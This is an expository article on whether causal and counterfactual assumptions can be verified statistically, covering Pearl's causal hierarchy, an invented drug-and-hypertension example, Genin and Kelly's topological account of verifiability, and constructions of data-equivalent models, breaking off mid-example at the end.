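# Whether the assumptions behind causal and counterfactual conclusions can be verified statistically

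## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal conclusion is a claim about what an action would do, or what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Data alone almost never yield such a conclusion, so the investigator also has to make assumptions about how the data arose. The question is whether any data could verify those assumptions.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, argue that no statistical test could verify any of a large class of assumptions, however much data were available. These include any assumption strong enough to let an investigator draw counterfactual conclusions from experimental results in general. Their argument uses a formal language that several disciplines developed over a century. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace one part of it to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who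 introduced what we now call potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and to Donald Rubin, who extended them to studies without randomisation in 1974. Another part, structural equations, goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and owes much of its present form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two approaches are compatible enough that one example can introduce both.

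### A drug that looks helpful

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard, 2020) describes an invented population of patients with a dangerous disease. Three variables are recorded for each patient, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the patient has hypertension (Z), takes a certain drug (X) and survives (Y). Four unobserved background factors also vary from patient to patient. U_r is natural resistance to the disease, while U_z, U_x and U_y stand for whatever else affects hypertension, prescription and survival, respectively.

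Three equations produce the recorded facts from the background factors:

- Z = 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1, and otherwise Z = 0.
- X = Z if U_x = 1, and X = 1 − Z if U_x = 0.
- If X = 1, then Y = U_r. If X = 0, then Y = U_y for a resistant patient and Y = 1 − U_y for anyone else.

The background factors are independent of one another and take the value 1 with probabilities 0.25 (U_r), 0.95 (U_z), 0.9 (U_x) and 0.7 (U_y). A quarter of the patients are therefore resistant. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and 95 percent of them do. Physicians treat hypertension with the drug, which 90 percent of hypertensive patients and 10 percent of the others take. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive.

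A set of equations like this, together with a probability distribution over the background factors, is a structural causal model. In each equation, the quantities on the right produce the quantity on the left. Hypertension enters the equation for the drug, so a change in blood pressure can change the prescription, but not the reverse. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation it appears in, so here the arrows run from Z to X and from X to Y. The full graph also marks the hidden link between Z and Y, since resistance enters both equations.

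In a population of 10,000 patients with exactly these proportions, physicians give the drug to 2,900, of whom 2,150 (74 percent) live. Of the 7,100 who go without it, 2,270 (32 percent) live. The observational level of the model consists of facts like these, about what an observer sees when the system runs undisturbed. An analyst with unlimited patient records would know all of them, including that survival is 42 percentage points higher among patients who get the drug.

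### Giving the drug to everyone

Suppose a public health official sees the gap and orders the drug for all patients. We can work out the result by replacing the equation for X with X = 1, leaving the other two equations and the distribution of the background factors unchanged. In a structural causal model, this replacement is called an intervention, and Pearl writes it as do(X = 1).

Under do(X = 1), the resistant patients live and all the others die, so survival is 25 percent. Under do(X = 0), when nobody takes the drug, survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40 percent. The official's order would therefore lower survival by 15 percentage points compared with a ban. The outcomes of each possible intervention make up the experimental level. At this level the drug is harmful, although the patient records suggest that it helps.

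The reason is that resistance makes survival more likely and, by causing hypertension, also makes physicians more likely to prescribe the drug. Of the 2,900 patients who take the drug, 2,150 are resistant, compared with only 350 of the 7,100 who do not take it. Comparing the two groups therefore largely means comparing resistant patients with non-resistant ones. Statisticians speak of confounding when treatment and outcome share a cause, so that their association differs from the treatment's effect on the outcome.

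If an experiment is possible, it can remove the confounding without anyone knowing the equations. If a coin decides who takes the drug, the coin replaces the physicians' equation for X, and resistance no longer affects who is treated. About a quarter of each group will be resistant. In a large enough trial, the survival rates will settle at 25 percent with the drug and 40 percent without it, which are the experimental facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains randomised trials in the same terms. In its example of a drug for hypertension, factors such as education and health insurance normally influence who takes the drug, but they no longer do so among the subjects of a trial.

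Even a randomised trial depends on a causal assumption. Anyone who concludes that a treatment works because it correlates with recovery after randomisation assumes that a treatment with no effect would not have correlated with recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this assumption as a special case of the Markov condition, a more general principle linking causes to probabilities. Few people worry about this assumption in randomised trials.

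### What would have happened to the same patient

The official asked about a policy, but a bereaved family may ask whether the drug would have saved a relative who went without it and died.

Two potential outcomes for each patient make the question precise. Y_1 is the patient's outcome with the drug, and Y_0 is the same patient's outcome without it. In a structural causal model, both have definite values, found by holding the patient's background factors fixed and solving the equations for Y, once with X = 1 and once with X = 0. The effect of the drug on that patient is Y_1 − Y_0.

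Two conditions connect this notation to records of real people. First, the outcome observed in a patient who takes the drug must be Y_1, which presupposes that "taking the drug" means one definite thing. Second, one patient's outcome must not depend on who else receives treatment. Wang and colleagues note that vaccination violates the second condition, since a person's risk of infection depends on how many of their neighbours have had the vaccine.

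Even when both conditions hold, nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same individual. Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one. The school can record only one of the two test scores, so it cannot observe the programme's effect on that child.

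Holland saw two ways around the problem. In a laboratory, one can often assume that nothing relevant changes between trials, or that two specimens are alike, and treat one measurement as a stand-in for another. People do the same when they flick a light switch and conclude that the flick turned on the light. Holland wrote that careful work may make such assumptions convincing, but they are untestable, and the scientist "can never be absolutely certain". The statistical approach estimates the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual. This average effect equals the average of Y_1 minus the average of Y_0, and an investigator can estimate the two averages from different people. Randomisation justifies this because a coin toss is independent of everybody's potential outcomes, so the people who get the drug have, up to chance, the same average Y_1 as the whole population.

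The average effect of a treatment may not match its effect on any individual. It would match everyone's if the treatment had the same effect on each person. Holland noted that estimating the average effect in different subgroups can refute this assumption if the averages differ, but can only make it plausible if they agree. In the drug example, a trial that recorded blood pressure before treatment would refute it, since the drug raises survival by 30 percentage points among hypertensive patients and lowers it by 29 points among the rest.

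The drug model's equations are known, so we can calculate outcomes for these patients that no real study could determine. The table groups the 10,000 patients by resistance and by what the physicians did, and gives the number in each group who would survive either way.

| Patients | Number | Would live with the drug | Would live without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant, took the drug | 2,150 | 2,150 | 1,505 |
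| Not resistant, took the drug | 750 | 0 | 225 |
| Resistant, did not take it | 350 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant, did not take it | 6,750 | 0 | 2,025 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |

The family's question can now be answered with a probability. Of the 4,830 patients who died without the drug, only the 105 who were resistant, or 2.2 percent, would have lived with it, so the drug would almost certainly not have saved the relative. The same table shows that the drug would have killed all but 245 of the 2,270 untreated patients who survived. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the physicians were good at picking out the patients who stood to gain, although a rule of treating everyone would be catastrophic.

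Such facts make up the counterfactual level, which concerns how the outcomes of different interventions on the same individual are related. Another example is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the share of individuals who would have the outcome with the treatment but not without it. Here, these are the resistant patients with U_y = 0, who would live with the drug and die without it. They make up 7.5 percent of the population. The drug would kill another 22.5 percent, who would otherwise live. A trial would find the difference between the two shares, a 15-point loss in survival.

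Wang and colleagues borrow an example that separates the two upper levels, experimental and counterfactual. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is worth as much as calling tails, so the effect of your choice is zero at the experimental level. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes experimental questions as typically looking forward to an action and counterfactual ones as looking back to an event.

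The levels form a hierarchy. The full set of counterfactual facts about a model determines the experimental facts, just as the bottom row of the table follows from the rows above it. The experimental facts in turn determine the observational ones, which are the results of an intervention that changes nothing. Observational facts generally do not determine experimental facts, and experimental facts generally do not determine counterfactual ones.

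### Identified quantities and licensing assumptions

All of these answers came from known equations. A real investigator doesn't know the equations and has only data from one or two of the levels and some beliefs about how the data arose. The question of what can be learned from these is separate from how many patients the study needs. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished the problems caused by finite samples from the limits on what can be learned "even from an infinite number of observations".

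Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a definition of identification that covers most of the specialised ones. Adapted to causal models, the definition starts with every model that satisfies the investigator's assumptions and groups together those that give exactly the same distribution of the available data. Models in the same group are data-equivalent. A quantity is identified if, within each group, it has the same value in every model, so that the data distribution and the assumptions together determine it. If its value differs between two data-equivalent models, no amount of the same sort of data can show which value is correct.

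The drug example shows what an assumption can buy. Suppose that the investigator has only the patient records, and assumes that among patients with the same blood pressure status, who gets the drug is independent of the potential outcomes. The investigator can then compare like with like. Among hypertensive patients, everyone who takes the drug survives, against 70 percent of those who do not. Among the others, the figures are 1.6 percent with the drug and 30.7 percent without it. Hypertensive patients make up 23.75 percent of the population, so weighting the two groups by their size gives

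- with the drug: 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25
- without the drug: 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.307 = 0.40

These are the true experimental values, obtained without an experiment. The method works because the assumption is true in this model. Apart from blood pressure, only U_x affects the prescription, and U_x affects survival only through the drug. If the physicians had also acted on an unrecorded sign of resistance, the same calculation would still have been possible, but its answer would have been wrong.

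An assumption under which a causal or counterfactual quantity becomes identified is a licensing assumption, after Ibeling and Icard's talk of assumptions that "license" causal inferences. Five of them, or families of them, do much of the work in practice:

- No unmeasured confounding is the assumption just used, that given the measured variables, who gets the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes.
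- A valid instrument is a variable that shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no unmeasured cause with the outcome, to which Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, add the standard condition of monotonicity: the instrument never pushes some people towards the treatment and others away from it.
- Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the causal graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel.
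- Linear equations with non-Gaussian noise make each variable a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an independent background term that does not follow the bell curve, and under these conditions observations alone can reveal which variable causes which.
- Cross-world assumptions relate an individual's outcomes under incompatible interventions, for example by ruling out that a drug ever kills a patient who would have lived without it, which in the drug model is false of 22.5 percent of the patients.

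## What it means to verify a hypothesis with statistics

A single white raven disproves the claim that all ravens are black, but random samples seldom refute a hypothesis so conclusively. A fair coin may land heads a thousand times in a row, and so may a coin that favours tails, so a record of tosses is logically compatible with every probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1. If verifying a hypothesis meant excluding all possibility of error, nobody could verify any hypothesis from random samples, causal or otherwise. Asking whether causal assumptions can be verified is therefore only interesting under a standard that ordinary statistical hypotheses can meet.

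In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) proposed a definition of verifiability that many ordinary hypotheses satisfy, and Ibeling and Icard build on it.

### Bounded error and convergence

The investigator starts with a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true source of the data, and draws independent samples from the true one. A hypothesis is a subset of these distributions. "The coin favours heads", for example, stands for all the distributions that give heads a probability above 0.5. A test is a rule that, for any given sample, either accepts the hypothesis or suspends judgement. A hypothesis is verifiable if, for every positive number α, however small, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, with two properties:

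- If the hypothesis is false, the chance of accepting it is at most α at every sample size.
- If the hypothesis is true, the chance of accepting it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

Neither property is useful alone, because a test that never accepts the hypothesis has no chance of accepting it wrongly, and a test that always accepts it is sure to accept it when it is true.

A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable, and decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable.

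Genin and Kelly also define a weaker kind of success, verification in the limit, which drops the bound on error. It requires a method of producing conjectures that meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the method produces a particular conjecture entailing it must approach 1 as the sample grows. If the hypothesis is false, this must not happen for any conjecture that entails it. The method may produce any number of mistaken conjectures first, so an investigator who already holds the right one may have no way of knowing that it is right.

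### What tosses can show about a coin

Take a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is unknown. The hypothesis that the bias is not 0.5 is verifiable. The investigator accepts it whenever the share of heads differs from 0.5 by at least a margin that shrinks with the number of tosses n. Adapted to this two-sided question, the margin in Genin and Kelly's proof is

t_n = √( ln(π²n² / 3α) / 2n )

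With α = 0.05, the margin is 0.26 after 100 tosses, 0.034 after 10,000 and 0.004 after a million. The chance that a fair coin reaches the margin after n tosses is at most 6α/(π²n²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that a sample average strays far from the true mean. Over all n, these bounds add up to α, so someone who repeated the test after every toss, forever, would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever calling a fair coin biased.

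If the coin is biased, the share of heads approaches the true bias while the margin approaches zero, so the chance of acceptance approaches 1. Smaller biases take more tosses to detect. After a million tosses, the test will almost certainly detect a bias of 0.51. For a bias of 0.5001, the margin does not even shrink to the size of the 0.0001 discrepancy until about 2.4 billion tosses.

The hypothesis that a coin's bias is exactly 0.5 is not verifiable. Suppose a test accepted it 90 percent of the time when a fair coin was tossed 1,000 times. Moving the bias from 0.5 to 0.5001 changes the probability of any set of results of 1,000 tosses by less than a third of a percentage point, so the test would also accept the hypothesis more than 89 percent of the time for the coin with a bias of 0.5001. A test with a larger sample would detect that coin's unfairness, but it would still miss a bias close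 enough to 0.5. The hypothesis can therefore be refuted but not verified. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) uses it as a model case, in which tosses can falsify the claim that a coin is fair but not the claim that it is biased.

An investigator can settle both claims in the limit by conjecturing "fair" when the share of heads is within the margin and "biased" otherwise. Whatever the coin's bias, the chance of a wrong conjecture approaches zero as the number of tosses grows. But after 10,000 tosses this method will almost always call a coin with a bias of 0.51 fair, and no sample size lets the investigator put a useful bound on the chance that a conjecture of "fair" is wrong.

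These results do not depend much on the details of the definition. Genin and Kelly prove that the same hypotheses are verifiable if the total chance of error over all sample sizes is bounded, as it is in the coin test. Ibeling and Icard require only tests that meet some error bound, while Genin and Kelly require tests for every bound, but both definitions cover the same hypotheses. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* adds a requirement motivated by replication, that a larger study should not have a much lower chance of correctly rejecting a hypothesis than a smaller one. Some textbook tests violate this requirement, as does the test in Genin and Kelly's proof. But every refutable hypothesis has a test whose chance of correct rejection never falls by as much as α when the sample grows.

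### Five pairs of hypotheses about a coin

A hypothesis can be verifiable even if the investigator can't tell in advance how much data will be needed. *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two kinds of consistency that statisticians therefore distinguish for a test that chooses between rival hypotheses. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution in either hypothesis, the chance of a wrong verdict approaches zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the worst of these chances, taken over all the distributions, approaches zero. Only uniform consistency lets the investigator choose a sample size in advance that will keep the chance of a wrong verdict below a chosen level, whichever distribution is the true one.

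*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) shows the range of possibilities with five pairs of hypotheses about a coin's bias. In the table, ε is any fixed positive number that leaves both hypotheses possible.

| Bias under one hypothesis | Bias under its rival | Best available guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 − ε | Above 0.5 + ε | Uniform consistency |
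| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Pointwise consistency, with a bound on wrong verdicts in both directions if the test may suspend judgement |
| At most 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Pointwise consistency, with a bound on wrongly accepting "above 0.5" |
| A rational number | A rational number plus √2 | Pointwise consistency, with no bound on error |
| A rational number | An irrational number | No consistent test |

When a gap separates the hypotheses, the investigator can choose the one favored by the majority of the tosses. If ε is 0.01, about 23,000 tosses bring the chance of a wrong verdict below 1 percent for every coin that either hypothesis allows.

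Without the gap, the bias can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, so no fixed number of tosses is enough. The investigator can still limit the chance of a wrong verdict by tossing until the share of heads is clearly above or below 0.5. This works for both hypotheses, "below 0.5" and "above 0.5", only because neither includes the fair coin. If "at most 0.5" replaces "below 0.5", any test likely to accept the new hypothesis for a fair coin would also be likely to accept it for a coin with a bias slightly above 0.5. "At most 0.5" can therefore only be refuted, though "above 0.5" can still be verified.

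Whether a hypothesis can be verified statistically depends on which alternatives the investigator has already ruled out. Even the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair becomes decidable if the investigator knows that the coin's bias is either 0.5 or at least 0.6. Likewise, some causal assumptions become testable once others are assumed.

The last two rows show the outer limit of what convergence can achieve, though nobody needs to know whether a coin's bias is rational. Rational numbers and rational numbers plus √2 (such as √2 − 1, about 0.414) both lie arbitrarily close to any bias, so no bound on error is possible. But each hypothesis has countably many members, so the investigator can write both out as numbered lists. After n tosses, the test checks the first n entries of each list for biases that fit the observed share of heads. It accepts a hypothesis if its list has a fitting bias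 at a lower number than any on the other list. The true bias is somewhere on one of the lists, and with enough tosses the data will exclude the finitely many entries on the other list up to the same number. Nobody can say in advance how many tosses that takes, because nobody knows where on the list the true bias is.

Even this is impossible when the two hypotheses are that the bias is rational and that it is irrational. If a test converged on the right verdict for every bias, then for any rational bias it would, at some sample size, return "rational" with a probability above two thirds. Because this probability varies continuously with the bias, the same would be true throughout a small interval around that bias. The interval contains an irrational bias, which has a smaller interval around it where the test would return "irrational" with a probability above two thirds at some larger sample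 size. Repeating these steps gives intervals that can close in on a single bias, for which the test would keep switching between the two verdicts as the sample grows. That bias is either rational or irrational, so the test fails for it. This argument doesn't work for the fourth row, because the intervals may close in on a bias that belongs to neither hypothesis.

As Boeken and colleagues recount, Thomas Cover found in 1973 that a consistent test does exist if one removes a set of irrational numbers of total length zero. Whether a test exists can therefore depend on exceptions that seem negligible.

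### Closeness between distributions

Most of these results depend on which distributions are close to each other. The distributions of two coins are close if the coins' biases are close. More generally, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, two distributions are close if they give nearly the same probability to every outcome.

Continuous measurements need more care because they can be read only with finite precision. In a series of instruments, the first might always read exactly 1, the second exactly 1/2, the third exactly 1/3, and so on. At any given finite precision, instruments far enough along the series are indistinguishable from one that always reads 0. Yet the probability of reading exactly 0 is zero for every instrument in the series and one for the instrument that always reads 0. Weak convergence, the usual notion of convergence, ignores such outcomes. A sequence of distributions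 converges weakly to a distribution P if the probability of every region whose boundary has probability zero under P approaches that region's probability under P.

A hypothesis is open in the weak topology if no sequence of distributions outside it converges weakly to a distribution inside it. A hypothesis is closed if its negation is open. For a coin, "the bias is above 0.5" is open, because a sequence of biases at or below 0.5 cannot converge to one above 0.5. "The bias is exactly 0.5" is not open. In Genin and Kelly's example, the biases 0.5 + 1/2ⁿ (1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on) all differ from 0.5 but converge to it.

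Genin and Kelly's main theorem is that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets in the weak topology, so the refutable hypotheses are the closed sets and the decidable ones are the sets that are both open and closed. They also show that the hypotheses verifiable in the limit are the countable unions of closed sets. Boeken and colleagues show that rival hypotheses have a consistent test if and only if each is such a union. For example, no consistent test can determine whether a coin's bias is rational or irrational, because the set of irrational biases is not a countable union of closed sets.

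The proof that a verifiable hypothesis must be open generalises the argument about the fair coin. If a hypothesis is not open, it has a member P that is the limit of distributions Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, all outside the hypothesis. If tests verify the hypothesis, then at some sample size k, the chance of accepting it under P is well above α. For samples of that size, the distribution under Qₙ converges to the distribution under P as n grows, and the chance of acceptance converges with it. For large enough n, the test therefore accepts the hypothesis under Qₙ with probability above α, which violates the bound on error because Qₙ is outside the hypothesis.

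The other half of the proof builds a test for any open hypothesis from simple parts. The simplest open hypotheses are claims that some event has a probability above a given number, and each can be verified with a one-sided version of the margin from the coin example. To verify several such claims together, the investigator accepts when all of the individual tests accept. To verify that at least one claim on an infinite list is true, the investigator gives the first claim an error allowance of α/2, the next α/4, the next α/8 and so on, and starts testing one more claim with each new observation. Every open hypothesis is a countable "or" of finite "and"s of simple claims, so these methods cover them all. An infinite "and" of verifiable claims may not be verifiable. For example, "the bias is within 1/k of 0.5" is verifiable for each whole number k, but all these claims together mean that the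 coin is exactly fair, which can't be verified.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution and that the tests are feasible. A test is feasible if a sample has zero chance of landing exactly on the boundary between accepting and not accepting, where no finite measurement could determine which side it is on. To guarantee enough feasible tests, Genin and Kelly restrict the distributions they consider. Discrete distributions and those with a probability density, such as the bell curve, meet the restriction. With a finite number of yes-or-no variables, as in the drug example, every test is feasible.

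The theory would fail without feasibility or a similar condition. Boeken and colleagues discuss an example by Amir Dembo and Yuval Peres in which a source produces the same real number every time, and the question is whether that number is rational. Someone who could read infinitely many decimal places would know after one observation, even though the irrational numbers are not a countable union of closed sets. No real instrument can do this, so Boeken and colleagues admit only tests with finite precision. When such a test accepts or rejects, a sufficiently small change to the sample doesn't alter the verdict, and for all other samples the test suspends judgement. With these tests they need no assumption about densities, and they can show, for instance, that conditional independence given a continuous variable has no consistent test unless one restricts the distributions further.

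Their results require independent samples, and they leave the extension to dependent data unsolved. Ibeling and Icard do extend the theorem to experiments, for an idealised investigator who draws a sample from every conceivable experiment at each step. The hypotheses this investigator can verify are again the open ones.

### Exact hypotheses and data-equivalent models

So far, every hypothesis has been a set of distributions. A causal assumption is a claim about models, and different models may give the same distribution of the data. A causal assumption can therefore be unverifiable because a model that satisfies it gives the same distribution as one that violates it, which is a separate problem from two distributions being close.

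The hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair is unverifiable because other biases produce data distributions arbitrarily close to a fair coin's. Each of those distributions still differs from the fair coin's, so the hypothesis is refutable and an investigator can settle it in the limit. In practice, the investigator can make a weaker claim, such as that the bias lies strictly between 0.49 and 0.51, which is open and hence verifiable. After a million tosses, the investigator can accept this weaker hypothesis, with at most a 5 percent chance of error, if the share of heads is between 0.494 and 0.506.

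If two models are data-equivalent and an assumption is true in one and false in the other, a test has the same chance of accepting the assumption in both, because that chance depends only on the distribution of the data. To verify the assumption, the chance would have to approach 1 in the model where the assumption is true and stay below α in the model where it is false, which is impossible. Dropping the bound on error does not help, because a method would still have to converge to a conjecture in one model but not in the other, while its conjectures have the same probabilities in both.

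Plummer (2026) shows in *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* that no test can reliably distinguish two rival hypotheses if some distribution belongs to both. Under that distribution, the probabilities of the two verdicts add up to one, and each verdict is an error for one of the hypotheses. The worst-case error rates of any test therefore add up to at least one at every sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and guessing. In Plummer's example, a population mixes two bell curves, and the test must decide whether the first has a higher mean than the second. Swapping the labels "first" and "second" leaves the distribution unchanged, so it belongs to both hypotheses. In simulations, the two error rates added up to about one however large the sample was.

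Worst-case error rates add up to at least one both for choosing between data-equivalent models and for testing whether a coin is fair or biased, so they don't distinguish the two problems. But for any fixed bias of the coin, enough data eventually lead to the right verdict. With data-equivalent models, there is a distribution for which no verdict is right in both models, however much data we collect. Nothing of substance is lost in Plummer's example, because the labels are a convention, but data-equivalent causal models can disagree about whether a drug kills people.

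How much this matters for a causal question depends on how many distributions its two answers share. If the question is identified, the answers share none, and a statistical test can answer it directly. Bhadane and colleagues call a yes-or-no question non-identifiable if its answers share every distribution, and partially identifiable if they share only some. In the partial case, the data may or may not answer the question, and Bhadane and colleagues propose tests with a separate verdict for when they don't.

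An assumption can therefore be refutable even if it can't be verified. The assumption that a drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it implies that survival is at least as high with the drug as without. In the earlier example, a trial would refute this assumption by finding survival of 25 percent with the drug and 40 percent without it. But if the figures were reversed, the drug might have saved 15 percent of the patients and killed nobody, or saved 22.5 percent and killed 7.5 percent. Both possibilities give the same two survival rates, so enrolling more patients would measure those rates more precisely but couldn't distinguish between the possibilities.

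## Why observations do not fix effects, and experiments do not fix counterfactuals

For any set of observations, there are models that fit it but disagree about what an action would do. Experiments leave a similar problem, because for almost any set of experimental results, there are models that fit all of it but disagree about what would have happened to the same individual under a different action. Both claims have short proofs that construct such models.

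### A model in which nothing affects anything

Consider the drug example again, leaving out blood pressure for the moment. The records of the 10,000 patients come down to four numbers.

| | Lived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 2,150 | 750 |
| Did not take it | 2,270 | 4,830 |

A model in which the drug does nothing produces the same table as the original equations. Suppose that each patient has a single background factor U with four possible values, one for each cell of the table, with probabilities 0.215, 0.075, 0.227 and 0.483. Let X be 1 if U is one of the two values in the top row, and let Y be 1 if U is one of the two values in the left column. Since X does not appear in the equation for Y, giving everyone the drug or banning it would not change who survives, and survival would be 44.2 percent either way. Patients who take the drug still survive far more often in the records,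 because U determines both who takes it and who survives.

We can now change the equation for Y to Y = X, but only for the patients whose U puts them in the cell "took the drug and lived". If nobody intervenes, they still take the drug and live, so the table stays the same. But under a ban they die, and survival falls to 22.7 percent. In this model the drug saves more than a fifth of the population. The same kind of change can make the drug harmful, if the 2,270 untreated survivors are people whom the drug would have killed.

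| Model | Survival if everyone takes the drug | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| No effects | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| The drug saved every treated survivor | 44.2% | 22.7% |
| The drug would have killed every untreated survivor | 21.5% | 44.2% |
| The original equations | 25% | 40% |

All four models give the same distribution of these records. Ibeling and Icard show that the construction works for every observational distribution. They start from a model without effects, which always exists. They then pick a pair of values that the two earliest variables take together with positive probability, and let the second variable respond to the first only in individuals with that pair. The new model gives the same observations but a different experimental result, so no observational distribution fixes all the effects. Knowing the order of events doesn't help, since in both models the treatment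 can come before the outcome.

Recording more variables does not help either. If the records include blood pressure, the background factor must have eight values instead of four, but the rest of the construction is the same. In the first section, comparing patients with the same blood pressure gave survival rates of 25 percent with the drug and 40 percent without it, which were the true values. An analyst whose records came from the model without effects would have identical records and calculate the same two rates, but the conclusion that the drug reduces survival would be false.

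A lack of correlation also does not show that there is no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case where half the patients receive a treatment and exactly half of each group recovers. The treatment may do nothing. Or a quarter of all patients may be people who would recover only if treated, and all of them happen to be in the untreated group. In that case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters.

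### How much an artificial rival proves

The model without effects goes back to Suppes and Zanotti's *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (1981), a paper on common causes. If fever and headaches tend to occur together, a doctor looks for a disease that produces both. If the disease fully explains the correlation, the symptoms are independent among people who are alike with respect to it. Suppes and Zanotti proved that a variable with this property exists for any finite collection of two-valued variables with a joint probability distribution. Their proof lists every possible combination of values and defines the common cause as a label for the combination that occurs. Once the label is known, the value of every variable is fixed, so the variables are trivially independent. In *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time* (1988), Suppes stated the theorem for variables with any number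 of values.

The condition that a joint distribution exists can fail. If three quantities each equal +1 or −1, at least two of them must be equal. If separate experiments on each pair nevertheless found that the two quantities always had opposite values, no joint distribution would fit the results, and no common cause could explain them. Suppes and Zanotti had quantum mechanics in mind, where separate measurements do produce correlations that no joint distribution fits. The problem can't arise with patient records, because each record contains all the variables, so the records supply the joint distribution.

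Suppes and Zanotti wrote that the "artificial character" of their common cause severely limits its scientific interest, and that the mere theoretical existence of a common cause is often of no interest. A physician would say the same of a factor that determines in advance both who will take a drug and who will live. This is a fair reason to find the model implausible, but it comes from beliefs about how prescriptions and diseases work, not from the data. Those beliefs are themselves the kind of assumption whose statistical verifiability is in question.

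Some rival models are also plausible. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, someone rolls two dice and records their sum and their difference (the first die minus the second). In the obvious model, the dice determine both numbers, and neither number affects the other. But the sum also equals twice the first die minus the difference. A model that uses this equation for the sum gives the same sum and difference as the obvious model on every roll, but in it the difference affects the sum. If someone sets the difference to 0, the chance that the sum is 10 stays at one in twelve in the obvious model and rises to one in six in the other.

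### "No causes in, no causes out"

The slogan "no causes in, no causes out" comes from *Nature's Capacities and their Measurement* (1989) by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. It means that a causal conclusion requires at least one causal premise. Bareinboim and colleagues, and later Ibeling and Icard, present their theorems as formal versions of this slogan.

Cartwright's book defends a form of empiricism in which things have capacities to bring about effects, and scientists can measure those capacities under suitable conditions. Her slogan means that these conditions must include some prior causal knowledge. A randomised trial meets this requirement because the experimenter already knows that the coin toss decides who gets the drug and affects recovery only through the drug.

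The mathematical result shows that observations do not fix every effect, but they may still fix some and narrow down others. If every patient takes the drug, the records show how many survive when everyone takes it, because an order to take it would change nothing. They do not show anything about how many would survive without it. In the example, where 29 percent take the drug, survival under universal treatment must be at least 21.5 percent, because the 2,150 patients who took it and lived would still live. It can be at most 92.5 percent, because the 750 who took it and died would still die. The records cannot narrow this range further. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives these limits for any treatment and outcome with two values each.

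### Two models that agree on every experiment

A trial would settle the question about universal treatment, but it would not show how many patients the drug saves because, as Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can rerun the trial on the treated patients without the drug.

Ibeling and Icard isolate the problem with two models. In both, nobody takes the treatment unless an experimenter intervenes. The models differ only in the share of the population in each of four types, where ε is any number between 0 and 1/2.

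| If treated | If untreated | Share in the first model | Share in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |
| Lives | Dies | 0 | ε |
| Dies | Lives | 0 | ε |
| Dies | Dies | 1/2 | 1/2 − ε |

In both models, half of the patients live if everyone is treated, and half live if nobody is. In the second model, each half consists of the 1/2 − ε who live either way plus the ε who live only with the treatment, or only without it. The observations also agree, since nobody takes the treatment spontaneously. No experiment on these two variables, however often repeated, can therefore tell the models apart. Yet the probability of necessity and sufficiency is 0 in the first model, where the treatment affects nobody, and ε in the second, where it saves a fraction ε of patients and kills an equal fraction. If ε is close to 1/2, the treatment in the second model determines whether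 nearly every patient lives.

The second model is obtained from the first by taking one patient who would live either way and one who would die either way, and exchanging their outcomes without the treatment. The treatment now saves the first patient and kills the second, but the number of patients who would live with it and the number who would live without it are unchanged.

Bareinboim and colleagues ask about a single patient in a randomized trial. A coin toss decides who gets the treatment, and half of the patients in each group survive. One treated patient died. If the treatment has no effect on anyone, the probability that this patient would have lived without it is 0. If everyone's outcome with the treatment is the opposite of their outcome without it, the probability is 1. Every conceivable trial would give the same results in both cases, even though the treatment caused the death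 only in the second.

The same thing happens when dose and health vary by degree. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial that randomly assigns doses between 0 and 10. At each dose, health scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, about 2.8 points below the average for that dose. What would she have scored at dose 6?

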